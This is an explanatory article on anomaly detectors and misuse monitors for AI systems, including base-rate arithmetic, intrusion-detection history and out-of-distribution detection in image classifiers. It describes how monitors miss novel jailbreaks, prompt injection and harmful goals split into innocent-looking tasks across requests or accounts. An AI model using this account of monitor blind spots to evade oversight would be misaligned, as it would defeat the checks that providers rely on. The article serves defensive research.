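# Anomaly detection for catching novel misuse of AI systems, and why detectors miss unfamiliar attacks

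## What a misuse detector does, and why attackers favour the unfamiliar

Misuse is a person's use of an AI system for a harmful purpose that its provider forbids, such as preparing a cyberattack or running a fraud. To catch it, providers run a second program alongside the system, called a misuse detector or monitor, which reads what users write or what the system replies and flags suspicious cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company, which makes the Claude models, disrupted malicious operations in seven areas of harm between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations, surveillance, scams and biological misuse.

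Developers can build a misuse detector from examples of misuse that someone has already seen or thought of. Novel misuse uses a method or pursues an aim that is absent from those examples. An anomaly detector could in principle catch it, because it needs no examples of misuse. It learns from ordinary use and scores how far each new input departs from that. Researchers have long asked whether this works in computer security, and more recently whether it works for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude.

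### Two ways to recognise misuse

By the late 1980s, researchers who studied computer break-ins had separated signature detection from anomaly detection. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes both. Signature detection starts from a decision about which behaviour is undesirable, then searches for known traces of it. Anomaly detection treats everything unusual for a given user or computer as suspect. Signatures catch known attacks quickly but miss unknown ones until someone updates the list. An anomaly detector could flag an attack that nobody has catalogued, or an insider who abuses legitimate privileges in a way that no written rule covers. However, an attacker may be able to train it to treat illegitimate activity as normal.

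For AI systems, classifiers trained on labelled examples have largely replaced signature lists. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) trained theirs on 6,885 Polish texts, which more than 1,500 volunteers had sorted into safe text and five categories of harm. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used synthetic examples generated from written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Unlike a signature, such a classifier gives a graded score, and it may catch a variant that resembles its training examples without matching any of them. It is not guaranteed to flag a request that resembles none of them.

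The developer of an anomaly detector instead collects a large sample of legitimate requests. In a common design, a neural network converts each request into a representation, a list of numbers that encodes the request inside the network. The detector then scores a new request by how far its representation is from those in the sample. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different source than the data used to train the model or detector, and much of the work on anomaly detectors is called OOD detection.

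The classifier measures how closely an input resembles past misuse, and the anomaly detector measures how unusual it is. Neither measures harm directly, so an anomaly detector may flag a harmless poem in a rare dialect and miss a fraudster's ordinary-looking request for a polite business letter.

### From a score to an alarm

However it was trained, a detector produces a suspicion score. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a monitor by three choices: which part of a conversation it reads, how often it gives a verdict, and how it turns the text into a score, which in their experiments runs from 1 to 10. The operator then sets a threshold, and the detector raises an alarm when the score is above it. The choice of threshold depends largely on how many alarms people can review.

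Suppose a detector scores nine requests, giving the four malicious ones 9, 8, 6 and 3, and the five legitimate ones 7, 4, 2, 1 and 1. With the threshold at 5, three of the four malicious requests raise an alarm, so the detection rate (or true-positive rate) is 75%. The malicious request that scored 3 is a miss, or false negative. One of the five legitimate requests also raises an alarm, so the false-positive rate is 20%. Lowering the threshold can increase both rates, and raising it can reduce both.

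| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 75% | 20% |
| 2 | 100% | 40% |

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector scores a random malicious input above a random legitimate one. The nine requests form 20 pairs of one malicious and one legitimate request. The malicious request scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85, compared with 0.5 for random scoring.

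AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks inputs, so a detector can have a high AUROC and a badly placed threshold. Wróbel and colleagues changed the threshold calibration for crime in the smaller of their two models and tested the model on 520 toxic prompts, nearly all about crime. The detection rate fell from 70.2% to 55.7%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.974 to 0.959. They accepted the loss because the false-positive rate on real users' prompts fell from 1.20% to 0.63%.

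An average detection rate can also hide a failure on novel misuse. Suppose the malicious request that scored 3 used a method absent from the training examples, while the other three used familiar methods. At the middle threshold, the detector's 75% average would then combine a 100% detection rate for familiar misuse with 0% for novel misuse. A test set made up mostly of familiar attacks would not reveal this difference.

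### The argument from incentives

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda for machine learning (ML), makes the case for using anomaly detectors against misuse. Familiar strategies are far easier to identify and prevent, so malicious users have an incentive to try unfamiliar ones. A detector therefore has to catch misuse that was absent from its training. The paper identifies this as the central technical difficulty, because existing methods of representation learning, in which a network learns its own encoding of the data, have trouble finding representations that work for anomalies never seen before. Its evidence comes from images, where detectors could not reliably flag even random noise of an unseen type.

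Hendrycks and colleagues want an alarm to trigger a fail-safe policy, which makes the system behave more cautiously, and to bring the case before a person. They say the detector must catch most hazards with few false alarms, or its operators will suffer alarm fatigue and stop paying attention. They also warn that attackers may use ML to evade detection.

Each of these claims from the agenda could be wrong independently of the others. The one about incentives is plausible but conditional, because inventing a new method takes effort and an attacker has little reason to bother while an old one still works. Where defences hold, defenders' experience supports the claim. Cunningham and colleagues write that adversaries typically develop new attacks against defences that used to work. Axelsson had similarly argued that makers of commercial products cannot keep their signatures secret from intruders,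 so the more skilled intruders will vary their techniques.

The share of real misuse that is novel is harder to estimate. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. It had found them through automated safeguards and human investigators, so the count excludes accounts that both missed, and novel misuse is presumably over-represented among those.

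The claim about representations dates from 2021, and models have changed a lot since. In a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hendrycks and his co-author list the objection that more intelligent models will find anomalies easy to detect. They answer that even a superintelligence probably could not detect every malicious actor with a novel strategy, and that its warnings could still come earlier. That is a fair defence of the research, but it does not settle whether the particular failures of 2021 persist in later models. They also concede that researchers have paid little attention to adversarial anomaly detection, in which an opponent tries to defeat the detector.

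A fail-safe policy and human review are sensible responses to an alarm if enough of the alarms are real, and that share can be calculated. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a paper on computer networks, explains that when attackers are a small part of the user population, acting on every alarm is costly, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless.

### Why most alarms are false

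The base rate is the share of all inputs that are malicious. People tend to ignore it when they interpret a test result, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. He first applied this to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), where he concluded that false alarms limit what a detector can do more than missed attacks do.

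The calculation is Bayes' rule. Call the base rate *b*, the detection rate *d* and the false-positive rate *f*. Out of all inputs, a fraction *b* × *d* are malicious and raise an alarm, and a fraction (1 − *b*) × *f* are legitimate and raise one anyway. So

share of alarms that are real = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

Axelsson calls this share the Bayesian detection rate; most later work calls it precision.

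Suppose a service receives one million requests a day and 100 of them are malicious. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate flags 90 of the malicious requests and 9,999 legitimate ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% leaves about 1,000 false alarms, and one alarm in twelve is real. If all 100 malicious requests are novel and the detector catches only 10% of them, about one alarm in 1,000 is real at the 1% false-positive rate, and about one in 100 at the 0.1% rate.

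| Detection rate | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 10% | 1% | 10 | 9,999 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 10 | about 1,000 | 1.0% |

The ratio of true to false alarms equals *b* / (1 − *b*) multiplied by *d* / *f*, where *b* is the share of events that are misuse, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-positive rate. If a detector already catches 90% of misuse, raising *d* can improve the ratio only slightly, whereas *f* can still fall a hundredfold, which would improve it a hundredfold. Axelsson's example was a small computer installation with a million log records a day, 20 of which showed signs of an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion needed a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.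 Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduced that share only to 58%, so he thought the detection rate mattered comparatively little. It matters more for novel misuse, because a drop from 90% to 10% leaves one-ninth as many true alarms among the same number of false ones.

An actual day's traffic would include both familiar and novel misuse. Suppose 90 of the 100 malicious requests are familiar and 10 are novel, and the detector catches 90% of the familiar ones and 10% of the novel ones, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It raises 81 alarms for familiar misuse and one for novel misuse. Its overall detection rate is a respectable 82%, but nine of the ten novel requests raise no alarm, and the tenth is one of about 1,080 alarms. The operator also learns very little from the absence of an alarm, because 99.99% of all requests are harmless anyway.

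A false-positive rate of 0.1% is realistic, at least for a detector with a narrow target. Cunningham and colleagues tested a classifier on Anthropic's production traffic, with rules that covered only weapons capable of mass harm. It flagged 0.05% of the traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous version. At a million requests a day, the new classifier would raise about 500 alarms, true and false together. Because nearly all traffic is legitimate, its false-positive rate cannot be much above 0.05%.

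Wróbel and colleagues ran seven detectors on 3,000 random prompts from Polish users, and those with a broader scope did worse. Their own best model had a false-positive rate of 0.63%, and 77.65% of its alarms were real. Llama Guard 3 1B, a general-purpose detector from Meta, had a false-positive rate of 16.50%, and 7.82% of its alarms were real. Annotators checked only the texts that at least one detector had flagged, so nobody knows how much all seven missed.

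The 77.65% share looks out of place beside the table because of the base rate. That model's real alarms made up about 2% of all prompts, in categories that included vulgar language. If only one prompt in 10,000 had been harmful, then at the same false-positive rate fewer than 2% of the alarms would have been real, even if the model had caught every harmful prompt. *Baszta* (2026), a study of another Polish classifier, reaches the same conclusion from its test sets, one of which was 43.7% harmful and another entirely harmful. A broad detector can score well on such sets and have single-digit precision on real traffic without either result being wrong.

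Some recent evaluations now correct for this by recomputing precision at an assumed base rate. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, uses 1%, 5% and 10%, and *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that must judge actions before they happen, uses 8%. The correction helps, but the result depends heavily on the rate chosen. For the detector in the first row of the table, 91% of alarms would be real at a base rate of 10%, but only 48% at 1%. Insults may well be as common as these rates assume, but attempts to build a weapon are presumably much rarer.

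### What can be new about misuse

The 10% in the calculation treats novel misuse as a single thing. In practice a detector's chances depend on what is new.

Often only the method of an attack is new. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, and jailbreaks that share a method form an attack family. Someone who invents a new family may still want something familiar, such as help with a weapon that the provider's rules already name. The detector may still catch the attack, because the reply may contain forbidden material even if the prompt resembles nothing in the training examples. Cunningham and colleagues use this by having their classifier judge each reply together with the prompt that led to it.

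A detector's accuracy can depend heavily on what it judges. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on prompt injection, in which an outsider plants an instruction in material that an AI agent (a language model that acts through tools) reads while it works. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUROC of 0.99, while those that judged the content of the conversation reached 0.52, which is close to guessing. The gap is very wide, though the exact figures may not carry over to real agents because a language model wrote the agents' steps in these tests.

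A new kind of harm removes that second chance, because neither the prompt nor the reply matches anything on the provider's list. Pramod and colleagues argue that no one can know every harmful aim in advance, so every list is incomplete and benchmark results probably overstate real safety. Some omissions are deliberate. Wróbel and colleagues, for example, leave disinformation out of their five categories, partly because judging it requires factual knowledge that changes over time. An anomaly detector might still flag a new kind of harm as unusual, but a reviewer would then have to decide whether it is harmful without a rule that covers it.

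Misuse can also consist entirely of requests that look harmless. Anthropic has described an espionage operation in which the attackers broke their work into small, innocent-seeming tasks and withheld the wider purpose from the model. The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues splits each harmful goal into three to thirteen pieces, with a median of seven. A detector that scores one request at a time has very little evidence of misuse to find, whether it learned from attacks or from normal use, because each piece could be legitimate work on its own.

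Reading the whole conversation helps, up to a point. The monitors that judged actions reached an AUROC of 0.95 on these divided tasks. But timing also matters, because nobody can take back stolen data. Pramod and colleagues counted a monitor's first alarm only if it came between the agent's first commitment to anything harmful and the completion of the goal. Every monitor they tried did poorly by that standard.

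In 2000, Axelsson listed a version of this difficulty among the open questions, asking how much data a detector must examine before it can detect an attack, or before anyone can say that it has missed one. The amount of data examined at once also changes the base rate. If ten people, each using one account, send the 100 malicious requests in the worked example, a detector that scores whole accounts has to find ten accounts among far fewer than a million. A group that divides its work among several accounts may escape that detector too.

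## Network intrusion detection: the first attempts to catch unknown attacks

In 1987 Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, published *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, which became the starting point for much of the later work on anomaly detection in computer security. She hypothesized that exploiting a weakness in a computer system involves using the system abnormally. If so, a program could detect an intrusion by comparing activity with a profile of normal use, even if the weakness was unknown. For example, someone guessing passwords would cause an unusual number of failed logins, and someone using a stolen account might log in at odd hours or run programs the owner never uses.

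### Profiles of normal behaviour

Denning's detector reads audit records, which log who did what on a computer and when. It condenses them into profiles, each describing one measure of behaviour for one user or group of users, such as the number of failed logins in a day or the processor time a program uses. The detector compares each new value with the profile, reports an anomaly if they differ too much, and updates the profile as records arrive.

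Denning proposed several statistical tests for deciding whether a measurement is abnormal. The simplest compares it with a fixed limit. Another computes the mean and standard deviation of past values and flags a new value if it lies more than *d* standard deviations from the mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a normal value is flagged is at most 1/*d*² for any distribution with a finite variance, so with *d* = 4, at most 6.25% of normal values are flagged. Other tests combine several measures or use the probability that one type of event follows another.

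That guarantee is weak in practice. Suppose the detector keeps one daily measure for each of 1,000 legitimate users, with *d* = 4. Chebyshev's inequality allows an average of up to 62 false alarms a day, whereas normally distributed values would produce about one every 16 days. The true number depends on how often legitimate users do something far outside their habits, which nobody knows before watching them. Denning left open whether the method could separate intrusions from anomalies with other causes.

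Signature detection began with security officers reading through logs for traces of attacks, such as failed attempts to log in as administrator. Programs later took over the search. A signature can be a string of characters that indicates an attack or a rule about a series of events, for instance that one outside address has contacted many parts of a network within a minute. An intruder who makes the same contacts over several hours may not trigger the rule. A profile of normal behavior helps only if the attack changes something the profile measures.

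### The evaluations of 1998 and 1999

Before 1998, most tests of intrusion detectors covered a single system, a few attacks and little normal traffic. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) then sponsored a larger comparison at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory. Lippmann, Fried and colleagues describe the first round in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*. They could not share real traffic without exposing private information, so they built an isolated network that imitated a small Air Force base. Programs simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers sending mail, browsing the web and logging in to other machines. The laboratory launched more than 300 attacks of 38 types amid this traffic.

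Six research groups received seven weeks of data with the attacks labelled, and used it to write rules or train their detectors. They then ran the detectors on two more weeks of unlabelled data. Some types of attack occurred only in those last two weeks, which made it possible to compare the detectors' results on old and new attacks. The laboratory sorted the attacks into four categories: probes, which search a network for weak points; denial of service, which disables a machine or service; remote-to-local attacks, in which an outsider gains access to a machine; and user-to-root attacks, in which an ordinary user gains an administrator's powers.

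The main comparison allowed each detector ten false alarms a day, a false-positive rate of roughly 0.015% on a network with about 66,000 normal sessions a day. At that rate, the two best systems in each category detected, on average, between 63% and 93% of old attacks. They detected fewer than 25% of new denial-of-service and remote-to-local attacks, but in the other two categories they did not do significantly worse on new attacks than on old ones.

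Lippmann and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the new attacks resembled old ones. The new probes used the same network services as the old probes, and many of the new user-to-root attacks exploited a different weakness but left similar traces after they succeeded, so rules written for the old attacks still worked. Those rules mostly failed when the mechanism or the network service changed. The three best general-purpose systems completely missed nine of the fifteen new types, including all four that the laboratory had invented for the evaluation. Sometimes a small change to an old attack, such as a slower scan, was enough to hide it from a particular system.

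An overall average would have hidden much of this. The best system detected about 75% of all attacks with fewer than two false alarms a day, although it missed many of the new ones. With 120 attacks in ten days of testing, it raised about nine true alarms a day, so most of its alarms were real. That proportion depends on how many attacks the laboratory chose to launch.

The second round, in 1999, focused on new attacks. In *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, Lippmann, Haines and colleagues report on 18 systems from eight groups, tested against more than 200 attacks of 58 types. The laboratory added a Windows NT machine as a target and disguised some of the old attacks. It also supplied two weeks of attack-free training data as a sample of normal behaviour for developers of anomaly detectors. On average, the best system in each category detected 72% of old, undisguised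 attacks and 19% of new ones.

| | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack types | 38 | 58 |
| Systems compared at 10 false alarms a day | best two per category | best one per category |
| Old attacks detected | 63% to 93%, depending on category | 72% on average |
| New attacks detected | below 25% in two categories, similar to old attacks in the other two | 19% on average |

The 1999 figure is low even though the scoring was generous. The laboratory counted only those attacks that a system's developers had designed it to detect, and it accepted an alarm up to a minute before or after the attack. But the comparison included only 45 new attacks, four of them probes, so the figures for single categories are rough. No system detected any instance of ten of the 58 attack types. Four of those ten were new and four were disguised versions of old attacks, but two were old attacks in their original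 form.

### Were anomaly detectors any better?

Most of the systems relied on rules or on patterns learned from labelled attacks rather than on anomaly detection, so the drop from 72% to 19% mainly shows how badly knowledge of old attacks carried over to new ones. Denning's approach was supposed to avoid that weakness.

There is much less evidence on anomaly detectors themselves. One of the six groups in 1998 entered a detector that used neural networks to learn the normal sequences of events in the audit records of a machine running the Solaris operating system. It found all 22 user-to-root attacks on that machine, at slightly more than ten false alarms a day. Two rule-based systems found 77% and 91% of them at less than one false alarm a day. In 1999 an anomaly detector of the same kind found all the user-to-root attacks on Solaris, this time within the limit of ten false alarms a day.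 But there were only 11 such attacks, and two rule-based systems also found them all.

So the anomaly detector did well on a narrow task with detailed records, where rules also did well. Nobody had shown that it could catch the remote attacks that the rules missed. Lippmann and colleagues also found that almost all the 1999 systems reached their highest detection rate at ten or fewer false alarms a day. The exceptions were some anomaly detectors, which kept finding more attacks as their thresholds were lowered but also raised more false alarms.

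Many of the misses were due mainly to gaps in monitoring rather than to the choice between signatures and profiles. Some systems did not monitor the network service that an attack used, and others monitored it too superficially to show what was happening. Some machines kept no detailed audit records. An anomaly detector would have missed these attacks as well, because it cannot find something unusual in data that it never reads. Similarly, a monitor that reads only an AI agent's conversation will miss evidence that appears only in the agent's actions.

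The participants had little experience with Windows NT logs and did not know what to look for, so they detected few of the attacks on that system that give an intruder access or higher privileges. A later analysis found that the logs contained enough information to catch all but two of the Windows NT attacks with specific signatures, at far fewer than ten false alarms a day.

All of these figures describe research systems of the late 1990s, so they don't measure how often the intrusion and malware detectors in use in 2026 miss attacks that are new to them.

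### McHugh's criticism of the test data

John McHugh of Carnegie Mellon University soon published a long critique of the evaluations, *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*. It concentrates on the 1998 round, though McHugh still considered the evaluations the only large-scale attempt at an objective comparison. His main complaint is that nobody had shown that the artificial traffic resembled real traffic in the ways that affect detection. The laboratory claimed that its traffic was similar to traffic at Air Force bases, but it published no statistics to support this, except to say that words and word pairs in its e-mails occurred about as often as in real ones.

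This matters because the false-positive rate depends mainly on the normal traffic. If the simulated users were more regular than real people, all the detectors would raise fewer false alarms than they would on a real network. An anomaly detector would probably benefit most, since it learns what is normal from the same simulation and would then encounter little unfamiliar legitimate traffic. Lippmann and colleagues at the laboratory shared part of this concern. They warn that false alarms may have been low in 1999 because the traffic was light and its composition hardly changed, and they planned to check the rates on a live network.

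McHugh also objects to how the laboratory presented its results. It counted false alarms per day, which favored systems that examined only a few kinds of traffic and so had fewer chances to raise a false alarm. Developers could tune their systems to the simulation's mix of attacks and normal traffic, but an operator may have no way to find the right settings for a real network. The laboratory compared the research systems with a simple keyword detector that it described as typical of commercial products. McHugh calls this a straw man and thinks the laboratory should have tested actual products.

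His objections weaken the absolute numbers more than the comparison between old and new attacks. The evaluation tested each detector on both kinds of attack in the same traffic and at the same threshold, so unrealistic traffic alone would not obviously produce a gap as wide as 72% against 19%. The size of the gap still depends partly on the laboratory, which chose how different the new attacks would be from the old ones. The 1998 results, where the gap almost vanished in two of the four categories, show how much that choice matters.

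### Sommer and Paxson's "closed world"

By 2010, researchers had published many anomaly detectors for computer networks, but few organisations used them, and operators relied mostly on signatures. In *Outside the Closed World*, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why machine learning had succeeded in other fields but not in intrusion detection. A closed world is one in which the available examples cover every kind of case, so a program can safely assign anything unfamiliar to a known class. Neither network traffic nor the requests people send to a language model meet that condition.

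Sommer and Paxson argue mainly that machine learning is better at finding things that resemble its examples than things that don't. A spam filter learns from large collections of both spam and legitimate mail, then decides which a new message resembles more. An anomaly detector has examples of only one class and must draw a boundary around it. Sommer and Paxson therefore expected machine learning to be more useful for finding variants of known attacks than for finding unknown ones, the reverse of how researchers had usually promoted it.

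The argument applies directly to misuse classifiers for language models, but it is less certain how much it limits anomaly detectors for them. A large neural network has learned from far more varied data than any network monitor of 2010 had, and its representations may separate a new kind of attack from ordinary requests without labelled examples. Experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

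Errors also have unusually serious consequences in intrusion detection. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little, but a false alarm on a network takes up an analyst's time, and a miss can let an intruder do serious damage. The low base rate of attacks makes the problem worse. The same difficulties apply to language models, but providers can have a second model read a flagged request before any person does, which reduces the staff time spent on each false alarm. If the system automatically refuses every flagged request, though, false alarms block legitimate users instead.

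Even a perfectly accurate anomaly detector would report only that something is unusual. Sommer and Paxson use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between that report and what the operator needs to know. An unusual burst of traffic could be an attack, a faulty program or a new backup routine, and whether an activity is allowed depends on the organisation's policy. Requests to a language model are easier to interpret because a reviewer can read them and often see what the user wants. But the gap remains when the user hides their purpose or no rule covers the harm.

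Normal network traffic varies much more than outsiders tend to expect. The volume of data and the length of connections can change enormously within a short time. Sommer and Paxson suggest that averaging over longer periods can make these measurements more stable, though a detector may then miss a brief attack. Variation is probably at least as great a problem for language models, because their users write in many languages and about almost anything. Unusual but legitimate prompts are a common source of false alarms. Averaging over an account's requests could help when the user has steady habits, but it helps little with a new account.

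The last difficulty is evaluation. Real network traffic contains private information, so organisations rarely release it, and in 2010 many researchers were still testing detectors on the Lincoln Laboratory data, which was more than ten years old. Sommer and Paxson advised them to spend less effort on raising the detection rate and more on finding out why a detector had flagged one event and missed another. A high score means little if the detector has learned some accident of the test data. They also recommended focusing on a specific kind of attack in a well-understood setting, because a detector with a narrow task makes fewer serious errors and its alarms are easier to interpret.

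Providers of language models face the same conflict between privacy and open testing. They can test a detector on their own users' conversations, but outsiders usually cannot repeat the test, and public benchmarks often rely on attacks written by researchers or other models. Cunningham and colleagues achieved a low alarm rate with a classifier for weapons of mass harm, which fits the advice to narrow the task. That advice is harder to follow for catching novel misuse, because the developer would have to decide in advance which kinds of novelty to look for.

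## Image classifiers: why a model may not represent what it has never seen

Hendrycks and colleagues blamed missed anomalies on representations. Most experiments that bear on this claim use image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. The anomaly is usually a picture of something outside the list, and the detector has to flag pictures that fit no known class. These experiments involve no misuse, but researchers know which classes the network was trained on and can swap one unfamiliar class for another, which is rarely possible with real attacks.

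### What a classifier has no reason to learn

An image classifier works in two stages. The first converts a picture into a representation, typically hundreds or thousands of numbers. The second uses these numbers to compute a score for each class, called a logit, and the classifier picks the class with the highest logit. Training adjusts both stages until the correct class usually has the highest logit. This favours features (properties of the picture that the representation encodes) that separate the known classes, but not other features, even those that would make a new kind of picture stand out.

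*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that was trained on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then shown dogs. Fur alone would separate a cat from an aeroplane or a truck, so the network did not need features that distinguish cats from dogs. Its representations of the dogs largely overlapped with those of the cats, and so had mostly lost the difference between the two animals that was clearly present in the pixels. A detector that measured the distance between representations reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

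A classifier with more classes needs more features, so it should discard less information about an image. Li and colleagues measured how much remained in networks trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained a linear classifier to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones using the networks' representations of both. They call it an oracle, because a real detector does not get examples of the anomaly in advance. Even the oracle made mistakes on the harder sets of unfamiliar images. Its performance is a reasonable estimate of the limit for simple anomaly scores. Li and colleagues go slightly too far in calling its mistakes irreducible for any detector that reads the same representation, since a non-linear oracle might do better.

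### Three scores for unfamiliar inputs

Most detectors for images leave the trained classifier as it is and compute a score from its logits or its representation. Call the logits *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, one for each of *K* classes, and the representation *h*. The oldest of the three common scores is the maximum softmax probability:

maximum softmax probability = max over classes *c* of exp(*z*_c) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

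The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the score is the largest of them. A low value means that the classifier has no clear favourite, which the detector treats as a sign of an unfamiliar input. The energy score uses the logits without converting them into probabilities:

energy = *T* × log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is a constant, often 1. With this sign, a low energy indicates an unfamiliar input, though some papers reverse the sign. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives one picture the logits 5, 1 and 0, and another the logits 2, −2 and −3. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the maximum probability is 97.6% for both pictures. The energy is 5.0 for the first and 2.0 for the second. A threshold between those values would flag the second picture, but no threshold on the maximum probability could separate the two.

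The Mahalanobis distance ignores the logits and asks how far the representation lies from the nearest class:

squared Mahalanobis distance = min over classes *c* of (*h* − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*_c)

Here *μ*_c is the average representation of the training images in class *c*, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary within classes and how they vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to deviations in features that vary little. If the features are uncorrelated, a difference of 3 adds 9 to the squared distance when the feature's standard deviation is 1, but only 1 when it is 3. A large distance indicates an unfamiliar input. Researchers have since applied this distance to jailbreaks.

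The three scores perform similarly on average but can differ widely on particular sets of images. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares them on small photographs. Over six sets of unfamiliar images, the mean AUROC was 0.921 for the maximum softmax probability, 0.932 for energy and 0.920 for the Mahalanobis distance. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the Mahalanobis distance missed 93% of the images in one set, while energy missed 5%. On pictures of textures, the Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than energy, 0.942 against 0.889. Someone who doesn't know what the anomalies will look like therefore cannot tell which score to choose.

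Papers on images usually call that miss rate the "false positive rate at 95%", because they count familiar inputs as the positives. For a misuse detector, it corresponds to the share of malicious inputs the detector misses when it wrongly flags 5% of benign ones.

The two logit-based scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose, but a familiar picture can easily cause that uncertainty too. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so more than one label is correct. Li and colleagues found that the scores separated such photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The classifier can also be confident about a picture that belongs to none of its classes. On pictures of striped textures, the scores did no better than chance. Across 14 networks, they missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average when set to accept 95% of familiar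 ones.

The problem also occurs with text. Li and colleagues tested a language network that judges whether one sentence follows from another and was 96% accurate on its own data. At a threshold where random scoring would miss 95% of new examples, scores based on the network's logits missed more than 95% of the examples from one new collection and more than 92% from another.

Even when the representation contains the feature that distinguishes an anomaly, the Mahalanobis distance can miss it, because that feature may be one of a thousand and variation in the others can obscure it. Li and colleagues repeated the test with only a few dozen to a few hundred combinations of features, choosing the number that worked best for each set of anomalies. This raised the AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But the combinations that best revealed one set of unfamiliar images made the detector worse at finding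 others, so choosing them requires knowing what to look for.

### Training on sample anomalies

Outlier exposure gives the network examples of what to look for. During training, the developer mixes in pictures from outside the known classes and penalises the network for being confident about them. The quantity that training minimises is

average of CE(prediction for *x*, correct class) + *α* × average of CE(prediction for *x*′, uniform)

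where *x* is a familiar picture, *x*′ is a sample anomaly, and *α* sets how much the anomalies count. CE stands for cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the predicted probabilities move away from the target. For a familiar picture the target is its correct class. For a sample anomaly the target is uniform, the same probability for every class, so the network learns to give such pictures a low maximum probability.

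Training on sample anomalies often helps a model detect anomalies that resemble the samples. When Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with added outliers, it got better at detecting most of the sets of unfamiliar images they tested, but not handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. The network's accuracy also fell by more than ten percentage points on altered versions of familiar images, such as noisy ones, which it should still have been able to classify. An operator of an AI system would have a similar problem if training on sample attacks made the system worse at answering legitimate but unusual requests.

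Another option is to add an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network then recognised bottles and cans as outsiders, because they resemble cups, but it did not reliably do the same for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

The usual test of these methods can hide this dependence. A researcher splits a set of sample anomalies in two, fits the detector on one half and tests it on the other, so the test images are new but come from the same collection. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, compared this procedure with a stricter one, fitting the detector on several collections and testing it on a different one. The results below are average AUROCs for a linear detector fitted to the full representation and for a score that uses no sample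 anomalies.

| | ImageNet-1k | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No sample anomalies | 0.891 | 0.808 |
| Fitted, then tested on new images from the same collection | 0.989 | 0.945 |
| Fitted, then tested on a collection left out | 0.917 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet, about a quarter of the apparent gain from fitting the detector to sample anomalies carried over to an unseen collection. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the fitted detector did worse on an unseen collection than the score that used no anomalies. It had mostly learned to recognise particular collections. Adding more collections to the training data narrowed the gap but did not close it. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation set did no harm, so the problem is fitting many directions of the representation at once, not all use of sample anomalies.

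A developer who trains a misuse detector on collected jailbreaks could make the same mistake by testing it on new prompts from attack families it was trained on. Holding whole families out of training and testing on those gives a more realistic estimate of how well the detector catches unfamiliar attacks, though the result still depends on how much the held-out families have in common with the rest.

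### Why high density does not mean normal

A generative model can be trained without class labels or sample anomalies. It learns the distribution of the familiar data and can assign a probability density, or likelihood, to any new input. A detector could then flag inputs with a low likelihood, and a feature could affect that likelihood even if it didn't help separate cats from trucks.

In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained several kinds of generative model on CIFAR-10 and tested them on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The models gave the house numbers higher likelihoods than they gave to new images from CIFAR-10, according to a tutorial by RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research institute. A detector that flagged images with low likelihood would have treated the house numbers as more normal than the new CIFAR-10 images.

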